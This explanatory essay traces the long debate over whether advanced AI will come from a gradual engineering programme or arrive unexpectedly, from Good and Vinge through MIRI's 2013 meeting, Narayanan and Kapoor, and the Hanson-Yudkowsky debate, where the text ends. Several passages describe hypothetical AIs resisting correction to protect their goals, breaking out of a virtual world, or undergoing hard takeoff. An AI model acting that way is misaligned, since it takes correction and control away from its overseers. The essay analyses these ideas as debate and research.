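# Will AI Come from an Engineering Programme or Arrive Unexpectedly? The Disagreement and Its Effect on Safety Priorities

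## What the disagreement is about

Since about 2010, people who build artificial intelligence (AI) and people who study its risks to human survival have disagreed about how advanced AI will arrive. Many builders expected a long engineering programme in which makers would learn from crude early systems how to design better and safer ones. Many theorists of risk expected makers to be unprepared when AI became dangerous, and concluded that someone had to work out safety beforehand. Both groups were thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, and superintelligence, a system far better than the best humans at almost all of that work.

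Ben Goertzel, an AI developer then working on the OpenCog AGI project, set out the builders' view in an October 2010 essay, available on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He proposed building "artificial toddlers" and other early-stage AGIs, studying their ethics along with their cognition, and developing a theory of AI ethics from there. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had led the founding of the Singularity Institute in 2000, doubted that there would be time. In 2013 the institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, held a conversation about its strategy and published a summary. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested leaving many of the hardest safety problems until better AI tools could help with them. Yudkowsky answered that development might go faster than anyone would like, and that by the time the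 tools were much better, people might lack the time or ability to make progress before a hostile or indifferent AI arrived.

The disagreement affects whether researchers should develop safety theory now or wait until they have early systems to study. If the first systems have roughly the abilities of a toddler and stay at that level for a while, theorising before they exist is mostly guesswork. But if the first capable system leaves no time for study, people will have to rely on whatever theory they have by then.

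"Builders" here means researchers whose main work is making AI systems. "Theorists" means researchers whose main work is reasoning about existential risk from future AI (the risk of human extinction or something about as bad and as permanent). At first, theorists were mostly around the Singularity Institute. People have moved between these roles. *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, by Goertzel, recalls that Yudkowsky visited Goertzel's company Webmind in 2000 to persuade its staff to stop building AGI, or at least to think hard about safety. During the same period, Yudkowsky was developing a programming language, Flare, to create AGI himself, and he showed it to Goertzel. Goertzel later became head of research at Yudkowsky's institute.

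The problem they were arguing over is now called alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend and value. Yudkowsky's early term was Friendly AI, meaning AI designed from the start to stay beneficial as it improves itself. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he tried to describe the design features and cognitive architecture such a system would need. He also proposed a goal for it, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought better.

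### Four meanings of "unexpected"

Someone who predicts that advanced AI will arrive unexpectedly may mean any of these:

1. Nobody intended to make it. People link up machines or improve software for some other purpose, and a general intelligence turns up in the result.
2. Its date surprises people. A team is trying to build AGI and succeeds much earlier, or much later, than most forecasts had it.
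3. Its capability jumps. The new system is far stronger than its predecessors gave anyone reason to expect.
4. It has abilities or goals that nobody designed. The makers wanted an AI and got one, and then find things in it that they never put there.

A person can believe any one of these and reject the rest. Public surprise is poor evidence of a jump in capability. If every tenfold increase in computing power has so far added ten points to a test score, another ten points from the next tenfold increase continues the trend, even if the system passes the best human and makes the news. A gain of forty points would be a discontinuity, a jump in capability much larger than the earlier trend, or the growth in inputs, would predict.

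Theorists worry most about a late jump, from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which is called takeoff. A hard takeoff is one too fast for people to react to. The mechanism usually proposed is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do it better still. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues write in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the Singularity Institute's purpose is to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from such a process.

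Undesigned goals can do harm even without a jump. In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky asked the others to consider an AI that optimises for the number of smiling faces rather than for human happiness. In a laboratory the two goals might be hard to tell apart, because making people happy is a decent way to get smiles. An AI with enough power over the world would have more efficient ways, and Yudkowsky's AI ends up tiling the universe with smiling faces. Theorists use the term "context change" for the difference between the conditions in which an AI is tested and those in which it later acts. Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who were also present, thought this whole class of failure was implausible.

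### Three meanings of "engineering programme"

The builders' phrase is just as ambiguous. It can mean a deliberate, funded effort to make AI. It can also mean a design that its engineers understand part by part, as bridge engineers can calculate the load on a girder before any traffic crosses. Or it can mean a sequence of versions in which the makers see what goes wrong with one system and change the next. This is called iterative deployment when the makers release the versions to the public and use what they learn from each to make the next one safer.

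People can work deliberately towards a goal, with regular feedback, without understanding the underlying mechanism. Plant breeders did this for thousands of years, getting feedback every harvest, before anyone knew what a gene was.

Goertzel's plan needs deliberate effort and feedback, but not a design that people understand in advance. He suspected that any AGI running on realistic computers would be unpredictable to some degree. Yudkowsky did want such a design. He told a 2013 meeting that a Friendly AI would have to combine lawful probabilistic reasoning with a transparent utility function (an explicit ranking of outcomes that people can inspect), and that statistical guarantees based on past behaviour that had "seemed nice" would not be enough. In his chapter *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that the greatest danger of AI is that people will decide too early that they understand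 it.

The theorists wanted the strictest kind of engineering but did not think the field was on course to deliver it in time. The popular picture of the dispute as engineers against believers in a spontaneous awakening is therefore rather misleading.

### A deliberate product that nobody fully understands

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a vast body of text, mostly by predicting what comes next. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei, who left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, described the idea behind these systems, now known as the scaling hypothesis, which holds that relatively simple algorithms get better at all kinds of cognitive tasks when given more computation and data. He thinks he and the group who became his co-founders were among the first to recognise this, in 2019 and 2020, and he stressed how unlikely it had seemed. Companies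 then deliberately acted on the idea, building a series of models, each with more computation and data than the last. They could test each model before building the next, which gave them feedback between versions.

No one understands current AI systems part by part. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, quotes his co-founder Chris Olah's saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, but the mechanisms that produce a system's behaviour form during training. When a model summarises a financial document, its makers cannot say precisely why it produced one word rather than another. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. By 2025, Amodei reported, researchers had found over 30 million "features" (patterns of activity that stand for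 recognisable concepts) in one medium-sized commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. He guessed that even a small model might contain a billion or more. On that guess, researchers had catalogued about three per cent at most, and a catalogue of concepts still falls well short of explaining how the model uses them.

Theorists describe the technology in nearly the same words as Amodei. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that AI is "grown, not crafted", which, according to a review in Lawfare, is a core source of the danger they see. Amodei concludes from the same observation that interpretability research must speed up, while Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence with anything like current techniques.

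At the 2013 meeting, Steinhardt and Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics, held that examining the internal state of an "oracle" AI, one that only answers questions, should not be too hard. Yudkowsky replied that a program's internal state is often opaque to humans at first and becomes partly transparent only later. Language models have turned out much closer to his description. This supports the theorists' claim about undesigned mechanisms but has no bearing on whether capability jumps.

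### Good in 1965, Vinge in 1993

The idea that machines might quickly overtake their makers is about as old as the computer. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing as saying in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". But theorists usually start from a text by the British statistician I. J. Good, and MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* quotes him to answer its opening question.

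Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is among those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and Good named the result an "intelligence explosion". It would be the last invention that people need ever make, he wrote, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. (The FAQ's quotation ends just before that proviso.)

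Good also described how people would build the machine, much as an engineer would. He expected that by around 1980 the achievements of people and computers working closely together would attract large grants. Designers would find the right settings by successive approximation, using a mixture of speculation, theory and experiment. The machine would probably contain a very large artificial neural network and would learn from positive and negative reinforcement, so teaching it would resemble teaching a child. Forty-five years later, Goertzel described a similar machine that would learn like a toddler.

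Yet the same paper contains three of the four surprises. Good believed that the network could pick up the meanings of language by itself, without its designers first solving all the problems of semantics, so nobody would have designed its central ability in detail. He thought it fairly probable that if people could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the money, which is a discontinuity by the definition above. He also judged it more probable than not that all this would happen within the twentieth century, so the date surprised him too. He did not imagine the fourth surprise, an accident, since nobody builds a machine that might cost billions by mistake.

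Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, listed several routes to greater-than-human intelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. People might build superhumanly intelligent computers. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up". Links between humans and computers might become so close that the users themselves would count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge wrote that most people who talk about creating such minds are imagining an AI project. He thought less glamorous work on networks and interfaces could also get there, mostly without its developers recognising what they were doing, and that the internet might get there before any other project on his list.

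Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence was created before 2005 or after 2030, but he thought the trigger would probably be unexpected, "perhaps even to the researchers involved". He imagined them protesting that all their earlier models had been catatonic and that they had only been adjusting some parameters. In this scenario the researchers are still building AI deliberately, one version after another, and what surprises them is a sudden jump in ability from one version to the next.

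### Did any theorist expect an accident?

Vinge comes closest to the view that AI will arrive by accident, but for him a network waking up was one possibility among several. None of the leading theorists around the Singularity Institute appears to have held that view. In his essay "Staring into the Singularity", first written in 1996, Yudkowsky describes "someone" finding a way to raise the maximum intelligence on the planet, either by coding an AI or by enhancing humans. *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015), a long review of the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of that name, reprints the essay's opening, in which Yudkowsky calculates a date of 2021 from trends in computing speed and adds that personally he would like to do it sooner, which implies a deliberate effort. When Goertzel described the position he was attacking in 2010, he too presented it as a claim about people "actively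 trying to build" AGI, and Yudkowsky and Soares warn in their book about what follows if a company or group builds a superintelligence.

Among later writers, Goertzel sounds most like Vinge. In 2025 he described AGI systems as emerging from a "global brain" of people and computers. But he was promoting Hyperon, the AGI system his own team was building, so he can hardly have meant that AGI would emerge without anyone trying to build it.

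The dispute is therefore about the date, the jump, and the abilities and goals that nobody designed. The camps are not far apart in principle on the date, since neither claims to know it. In 2015 Goertzel expected human-level AGI within one or two decades, while the average expert guess was around mid-century, and he called the gap pretty minor. The date matters mainly to people who want a theory finished before AGI arrives and need to know how long they have.

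Goertzel agreed with Bostrom and Yudkowsky that science often advances through sudden breakthroughs, and with Bostrom that the step from human-level AGI to something radically superhuman would more likely take years than decades. He and the theorists disagree about whether, before that step, there will be systems weak enough to be safe and similar enough to their successors to be worth studying.

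The two sides disagree most sharply about undesigned goals, because what safety researchers should work on depends on how those goals appear. If they show up in ordinary systems, where people can find and correct them, it makes sense to work on prosaic alignment, which is research that assumes AGI will come from methods much like today's machine learning. Someone who expects them to stay hidden until the context changes has more reason to pursue agent foundations, the mathematical study of goals, reasoning and self-modification in idealised agents, done before any such agent exists.

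## The builders' case that AI will come step by step

Goertzel wrote his October 2010 IEET essay in answer to people who thought his work might kill everybody. After he blogged about OpenCog, many readers influenced by the Singularity Institute commented that they hoped it would fail. One compared building an AGI without complete certainty of its safety to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel called the belief behind these comments the "Scary Idea", which is that anyone who progresses towards advanced AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI" is highly likely to bring about an involuntary end to the human race.

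Goertzel had been the institute's head of research, and OpenCog was the only project he directed there. The institute and his company Novamente had both provided seed funding for OpenCog in 2008. The connection weakened when Michael Vassar succeeded Tyler Emerson as the institute's head. Goertzel gave up his title after the institute decided that OpenCog no longer fitted its focus, but he was still an adviser when he wrote the essay.

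### Four premises and Goertzel's answers

Goertzel had not found a clear argument for the Scary Idea anywhere, so he put one together from conversations and online discussions. It has four premises:

1. If someone picked a mind at random from all possible minds, it would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human value is fragile as well as complex, so an AGI with roughly human values is likely to drift quickly into something with little or no respect for them.
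3. Hard takeoffs are fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level of intelligence, and people will have little hope of stopping them.
4. Unless a hard takeoff starts from a "provably Friendly" design, it will very probably produce an AGI that does not respect people's right to exist.

He thought the argument made sense if you accepted its premises, but he found only the claim about random minds reasonably plausible. Even there, he wondered whether enough real-world intelligence might bring a sense of connectedness that discourages "squashing other sentiments". He did not think human values were fragile. They have changed over time and already take several forms, and he expected them to keep changing together with AGI.

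He was less sure about a hard takeoff, which he thought was possible, though he did not know how to estimate the odds. He considered it very unlikely until some AGI had "very obviously demonstrated" general intelligence at the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected the path to that level to be somewhat gradual. He thought that how well a takeoff then went for people would depend on features of the AGI that nobody had yet identified, and that researchers would find them over the following years and decades by experimenting with early systems.

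The rest of Goertzel's case depends on that threshold. If he is right about it, a toddler-level AGI with bad values can do only limited harm, and its makers learn something from it, even if values turn out to be fragile. But if a hard takeoff can start from a much cruder system, the experiments themselves are dangerous. Goertzel wrote that people who held the Scary Idea would object to his plan for this reason. He offered the threshold as his own judgement, without an argument for it, though he accused the institute of doing much the same with its premises.

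Besides artificial toddlers, Goertzel's plan included scientists' helpers, video game characters, and robot maids and butlers. Once researchers had drawn a theory from such systems, humanity would choose its next step, such as creating a superhuman AI capable of a hard takeoff, pausing AGI development because of the risks, or building an "AGI Nanny" to watch over the human race and keep dangerous technologies in check. Later in the same essay, he wrote that the human race was not going to halt technological progress voluntarily, which is hard to reconcile with a pause being an option.

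Goertzel also doubted that anyone could deliver the provable safety the institute wanted. A proof about a mathematical computer applies to a physical one only if current physics is right, and physicists have revised their laws before. "Friendliness" is also too vague to turn into the precise goal that a proof needs, since people understand their own values largely through experience and empathy. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that he thought might lead to provable safety, but it would need far too much computing power to be practical. His view had hardened by May 2024, when he published "Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept" in his newsletter, *Eurykosmotron*.

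Waiting also had risks. People die every day of diseases that an AGI might help cure, and Goertzel thought unaided human minds might not cope with the other dangerous technologies already under development. He accepted that AGI could, in the worst case, wipe out humanity, but he worried more that "nasty humans" would use early-stage AGIs for massive destruction or hurry to build a superhuman one. His own plan would create that opportunity, but he wrote only that people must think hard about such risks and protect against them.

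### Random minds and minds that people raise

Early in 2012, Goertzel revisited the essay with Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). Goertzel stood by what he had written and described a 2010 class at Rutgers University where the institute's Anna Salamon had told students that a superhuman AGI not built on an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked her why, she gave the argument about random minds. Goertzel thought it irrelevant because nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like architecture, then raise it in a caring way and integrate it into society.

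He asked the institute to repudiate the Scary Idea, publish a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser acknowledged that the idea was a common view at the institute but that nobody had ever published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He planned to formalise such arguments himself and write them up for whatever he still believed afterwards.

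Muehlhauser had a better argument than the one about random minds, and it came from Bostrom. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal (a goal pursued for its own sake). Bostrom added that some intermediate aims help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. One such aim is to keep one's present final goals, because an agent that abandons a goal is less likely to achieve it. If this is right, an AGI with a bad goal has a reason to resist correction, however carefully its makers chose the architecture.

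In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) argued about how much Bostrom's thesis implies for real machines. Goertzel, who did not care what was possible in principle, proposed an "Interdependency Thesis" that intelligence and final goals are closely linked in practice. If someone built a superintelligence only to calculate the decimals of pi, he expected that contact with the real world would very likely subvert that goal and leave the system pursuing something less idiotic. Muehlhauser could not see why a system would judge its own final goal stupid and drop it. Goertzel replied that a "wide range" of goals is not "nearly all feasible" goals, so Bostrom's thesis did not show what goals the AGIs people actually build would have.

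Goertzel was right that showing something is possible in principle doesn't establish how likely it is, but his own thesis doesn't establish likelihoods either. Even if intelligence and goals are closely correlated, the goals that go with very high intelligence might be bad for people, and he had only intuition to suggest otherwise. At the end of his exchange with Muehlhauser, he admitted that on both sides "reason is far weaker than intuition". He felt strongly that a properly raised OpenCog would turn out benevolent, but he could fully argue only that it might.

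He concluded from this that in a modern democracy a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while stopping someone else's takes either an ironclad argument or a great deal of hysteria. That seems accurate about politics, but it has no bearing on which intuition is correct.

Goertzel made his complaint more precise in his 2015 review of Bostrom's book. He wrote that Bostrom and Yudkowsky's arguments had some logical foundation, but that they often argued formally that a disaster was possible and then discussed it informally as if they had shown it was likely. He also thought they mistook a problem with one kind of AI for a problem with all AI. They pictured an intelligent system as a reward-maximiser, which pursues whatever its goal system rewards, however foolish. He preferred the "open-ended intelligence" of David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, who describe a mind as organising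 and changing itself in close contact with a changing environment.

### Wang on education

Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, argued from a similar picture of the mind that nobody can work out safety first. *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012) records messages the two exchanged over two weeks in April about the institute's recommendation to speed up safety research and slow down AI capabilities research.

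Wang defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system starts with some goals and derives others from them using its beliefs, which depend on its experience. The derived goals need not follow logically from the initial ones, and may even conflict with one another. Designers could therefore fully control the system's goals only by controlling all of its experience, which is practically impossible. Two copies of the same design with the same initial goals could end up with very different goals.

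On this view, the design makes a system intelligent but leaves it morally neutral, and its makers influence its morality mainly by educating it. Wang compared designers to parents, who cannot ensure that they have only a "safe baby" who will never become a criminal. But people need to know how a system learns before they can form a theory of how to educate it. He expected researchers to learn most of that theory by interacting with "baby AGIs", much as many people learn to bring up children by raising their own.

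He did not promise that education would work. Even an AGI with the right goals could do damage out of ignorance in an unfamiliar situation. Designers might guarantee safety by fixing its goals, knowledge and resources, but they would then have an ordinary computer rather than an intelligent system.

Muehlhauser answered by separating final goals from instrumental ones, which an agent pursues only as a means to something else. He agreed that an AGI's instrumental goals would change with experience, but argued that an advanced AGI would have Bostrom's reason to protect its final goals. He gave the example of a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to play through *Super Mario Bros* within 30 minutes. Nobody could predict its exact behaviour, but one could be pretty confident that it would finish the game. Wang and Muehlhauser were describing different machines. Muehlhauser's keeps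 its top-level goal, while in Wang's the initial goals may lose their influence as new ones form. Nobody had built either machine in 2012, so they could not settle the disagreement by observation.

Muehlhauser's other reply does not depend on which machine people build. He had published a list of open problems in AI safety, and most of them did not require anyone to know how to build an AGI. One reason people cannot tell an AGI to do what humans want, for example, is that they do not know what humans want, and philosophers and AI researchers could already work on that. Wang had objected earlier that people rarely agree on anything, so he wondered where a specification of the right goals would come from. That is a serious difficulty, but it is equally a difficulty for education, because a teacher also has to decide what to teach. (Muehlhauser was not claiming to be close to a solution. He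 agreed that Friendly AI looked impossible at the time, and said that hard problems often look that way before a few key insights.)

Muehlhauser asked whether Wang's faith in "more research on all related topics" extended to research on making bird flu deadlier. Wang answered that nobody currently had the evidence or arguments to ask others to slow their research for safety's sake. A reader of the dialogue argued that people are terrible at educating children, who routinely grow up to be awful, and that Wang had given a reason not to fund safety research but no reason to continue capabilities research. This seems right. If Wang is correct, it is unreasonable to demand a guarantee of safety before anyone builds an AGI, but it may also be unwise to build one.

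### The October 2013 meeting

Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three of their critics, Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei, on 27 October 2013. According to MIRI, Steinhardt was then a graduate student in computer science at Stanford. In the edited transcript (MIRI, 2014), Karnofsky says he called the meeting because he, Amodei and Steinhardt kept telling each other that MIRI's strategy was bad, but he did not really know what MIRI was doing or why.

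Much of the early discussion is about when safety has to enter a design. Yudkowsky thought that the makers of a safe AGI would need to have worked with great concern for safety "from the ground up". He knew of no technique for turning a powerful AI made of arbitrary parts into a friendly one. Muehlhauser compared the problem to autopilot software, where engineers choose a different architecture than they would if they only wanted something that worked with little effort. He suspected that the easiest route to AGI was "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which is not how anyone would start if safety came first.

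Steinhardt thought that the more technical work researchers do on safety, the later in development they can add it. Building it in from the beginning would take the least technical work, but safety researchers would have to do much more outreach. Amodei considered a case in which Google sold a broad visual system, built by statistical learning with no thought of safety, and somebody put it into a larger AI. He was sceptical that the result would necessarily be dangerous, and asked at what level of the system its overall goals start to matter.

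Yudkowsky conceded that not every part of a Friendly AI needed a proof. He was "basically happy" to include a module if engineers understood its learning algorithm reasonably well and it only formed beliefs about the world. He was frightened of the parts that choose policies, especially policies for modifying the system itself, because one error there could permanently distort the system's purpose. He thought builders who started with a Friendly architecture would have many places where they could use whatever method worked. He was much more pessimistic about people who started with whatever worked and then tried to fit a Friendly architecture on top. The disagreement was therefore about whether anyone could make the whole system safe after assembling it.

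Steinhardt and Amodei also thought that badly designed systems would mostly fail before they became dangerous. Yudkowsky had described an AI that simulates many policies and adopts whichever worked best the last thousand times. Steinhardt replied that such an AI might not be friendly, "but also it just wouldn't function", because it had no way to check whether its methods were robust. Amodei imagined an AI that grew up in a virtual world and broke out of it. Its makers might have unknowingly hard-coded false assumptions about everything outside. He said that perhaps a large fraction of potentially world-ending AIs would make that sort of mistake first, so there might be some correlation between an AI being safe and it working.

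Yudkowsky agreed that there was a correlation, but said it arose entirely because an AI has to work to be safe, and that an unsafe AI could still work. He said that for sixty years people had built AIs too weak to destroy the world because they understood AI so poorly. He expected an AI to discover its false beliefs when they conflicted with what it observed, but thought nothing comparable would expose a wrong goal.

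Yudkowsky had the logic right, but Amodei's point still partly holds, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 90 of every 100 dangerous designs also have a badly wrong model of the world and break down in the laboratory. That greatly reduces the risk. But the other ten are both dangerous and competent, and their makers may trust them more because they worked in the laboratory. To recognise those ten, the makers would need tests that detect bad goals as well as bad performance.

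Steinhardt expected commercial demand to help with giving AI the right goals too. He thought that as people wanted AI to do more complicated things, they would find it harder to specify the goals by hand and would look for other methods. This gave them a good deal of incentive to solve the problem before any superhuman AI existed. Yudkowsky asked, "Great! Who's working on it?" Steinhardt did not know of anyone, and Yudkowsky said he believed that would still be true in 30 years. Steinhardt then remembered some relevant work, in which a program infers an expert driver's preferences by observing their driving, but he did not claim that it came close to solving the general problem.

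Karnofsky, who evaluated charities, objected that everyone was talking as if people would one day give an AI its goal and press "go". He thought that if that day ever came, people would first have had many opportunities for testing and discovery that nobody had in 2013. He agreed that someone would have to solve the philosophical problems, but said that "the correct laboratory is the laboratory where you're able to poke your AI". This is perhaps the best short statement of the builders' view.

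### AI as normal technology

The builders' case in 2010 depended on capabilities growing gradually. Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, have since made a case that would hold even if capabilities jumped suddenly. Their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), compares AI with electricity and the internet, which they count as "normal" even though both transformed society. They contrast this view with treating AI as a separate species. They intend "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat it. The essay was still drawing attention a year later. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) treats whether AI is normal as the fundamental question.

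Their argument is about what happens between an invention and its effects. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the World Bank's website, divides this path into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, such as large language models. Companies turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Individuals begin to use the product, for example to make simple apps. Finally, people and organisations adapt, which can require new structures or laws. Each stage has its own speed limits. In September 2025 the two men published a guide to the essay in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. To show how slow adaptation can be, they cite air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernising it.

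They argue that the benefits and risks of AI arise at deployment rather than during development, so society has many chances to shape the outcome and need not worry so much about how fast capabilities improve. They think nobody should accept their view because a new model disappoints, or reject it because of a breakthrough. They also do not claim that AI's effects are predictable. Chatbot companions and "AI psychosis" surprised most observers, they note, while the AI manipulation of elections that many people thought imminent had not happened. They recommend resilience, meaning institutions that can react quickly to harms nobody foresaw.

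They reject fast takeoff without claiming that AI could never improve itself. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, was surprised that they had barely mentioned recursive self-improvement. They replied that it would not lead to superintelligence, because the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI lie largely outside the system and a better technical design cannot remove them. They also judged in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to it, but their case does not depend on that judgement.

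They make a bolder claim about safety, which is that people can control AI without aligning it. To them, this does not seem particularly hard or seem to require any scientific breakthrough, partly because they see few real-world tasks on which AI can outperform people by as much as it does in chess. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI does become much better than people at persuasion, any method of control that relies on human supervisors gets harder.

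Slow deployment gives people time to deal with risks that arise at deployment, but a capable AI agent could do harm while its developers are still training or testing it, before any customer uses it and before most of the speed limits apply. Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning is therefore strongest for unemployment, misuse of products and other effects of widespread adoption. It is weaker for the theorists' central fear, an AI that acts against its makers before they decide to release it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they could be badly wrong, and write that any error is more likely to be "wholesale" than slight.

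Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, expects human-level intelligence to take a long time for another reason. He does not think large language models will lead to it. Goertzel agrees that scaled-up language models will not become AGI, although he expects some combination of technologies to reach it by roughly 2029. Their view supports the builders' case because it leaves a further stage of research before AGI. It also weakens that case, because if AGI needs a different architecture, the systems people have studied most closely are not early versions of it, and what researchers have learned about making language models behave may not carry over.

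### The argument in steps

None of these people states the whole case, and they would not all accept every part of it. But the argument they share comes to something like this:

1. Weak but informative systems will exist for a good while before dangerous ones do. Goertzel needs this for his toddlers, Wang for his baby AGIs and Karnofsky for his laboratory. The test is whether AI progress has been gradual and predictable.
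2. By building and studying those systems, people will learn things about machine values and cognition that they could not learn from theory alone. The test is what the makers of AI have in fact learned.
3. Those lessons will still hold when the systems are much stronger. The test is whether safety methods and findings from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones.
4. People will use the time and the lessons, which includes stopping if the lessons are bad. The test is where researchers, companies and governments put their effort and money.

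If all four are true, it makes sense to put most safety work into studying real systems as they appear. Narayanan and Kapoor's case doesn't require gradual progress in capabilities, since they expect slow deployment to provide the time instead, but it still requires people to use that time.

Any one of these premises could be false while the others are true. Progress could be smooth without researchers learning anything about values from it. They could also learn a lot from weak systems and then find that a stronger one behaves differently once it has more freedom to act. Even if every premise holds, early theory could still be useful, because researchers can work on Muehlhauser's question of what humans want before the machine exists.

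## The theorists' case that the dangerous stage will surprise its makers

Karnofsky's approach of experimenting on an AI and learning from the results works only while the AI is too weak to do serious harm. Theorists have given several reasons to think this period will end before the makers realise it. Some of these reasons depend on a sudden, large jump in AI's capabilities, but others would hold even if it improved steadily.

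### Recursive self-improvement

Yudkowsky made the best-known early case for a jump in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for a 2008 book on global catastrophes. He had circulated a draft two years earlier (Yudkowsky, 2006). He took up Good's intelligence explosion and explained why humanity had not already had one. People learn, practise and make discoveries that help them make more discoveries, but their brains are much the same as they were ten thousand years ago. An AI that could rewrite its own code would be improving the system that makes the discoveries.

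He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium in a Chicago squash court. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each split causes *k* more on average, the *n*th generation after a single split contains an average of *kⁿ* splits. If *k* is 0.9994, a chain dies out after about 1,700 splits on average. If *k* is 1.0006, the level Yudkowsky gives for Fermi's pile, the reaction doubles roughly every 1,155 generations until somebody stops it. Fermi had calculated that *k* would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers, but the 57th layer looked like all the others to anyone stacking the bricks.

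The comparison shows that a small change in inputs can have an enormous effect, but not that intelligence has a critical point. It also shows why Yudkowsky wanted theory first, since Fermi wasn't surprised because he had done the calculation.

Late in 2008, Yudkowsky put the idea into an equation. Normally, a technology's level *y* depends on how long people have worked on it, so *y* = *F*(*t*). If the technology takes over the work, its rate of improvement depends on its own level, so d*y*/d*t* = *F*(*y*). Everything then depends on *F*. Suppose an AI starts at *y* = 1 and improves at the rate *yᵃ*, where *a* measures how strongly each gain speeds up the next. With *a* at one half, the AI takes 18 units of time to become a hundred times as capable. With *a* at 1, growth is exponential and it takes 4.6. With *a* at 2, it takes 0.99, and at time 1 the formula goes to infinity. (A real machine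 would run out of something first.)

These imaginary AIs all improve themselves, but they differ hugely in how much warning they give. Yudkowsky agreed that most self-improving programs would get stuck. An optimising compiler, for example, rewrites programs to run faster and can rewrite itself. It then does the same job in less time, but running it on itself again gains nothing.

In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Muehlhauser and Salamon tried to explain why a human-level AI would do better than a compiler. They listed advantages the AI would have as software. Nerve fibres carry signals at about 75 metres per second or less, while electronic signals can approach the speed of light. An AI can use more hardware than fits in a skull, its code can be edited by its makers or by the AI itself, and it can make copies of itself. Copying seems the strongest of these points, because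 it requires no clever self-modification. A company with one AI that can do research could run as many copies as its computers allow. But the copies may all have the same ideas, and they may have to wait for the computing power to test them.

Later writers have used "recursive self-improvement" more loosely. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies the term to the whole range from people doing almost all the research to AI doing most of it. By that definition, the process can start long before any explosion, and its makers can observe it.

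### Hanson's objection

Yudkowsky wrote his equation while arguing with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared. MIRI later published the exchange as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for very rapid self-improvement.)

Hanson thought economic growth had sped up abruptly with farming and again with industry, and that intelligent machines might speed it up until the economy doubled within weeks. But he doubted that one project would get far ahead of everyone else. He thought progress comes mainly from many small improvements that people make in different places and then copy, sell or leak to one another. A single AI could take over the world only if it improved faster by itself than all its competitors combined.

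Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool pitching to a venture capitalist. UberTool would collect productivity tools, use them to improve one another in secret, and then emerge to dominate one industry after another. Hanson thought the investor should be sceptical. He cited Douglas Engelbart, who helped invent the computer mouse and hypertext, partly to make his own team better at inventing. Engelbart's ideas spread through the industry, but his laboratory did not come to dominate it. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools were not recursive enough, since they left the inventors' brains as they were. Hanson answered that if recursion meant adding a power to the growth equation, nobody yet knew which AIs would do that.

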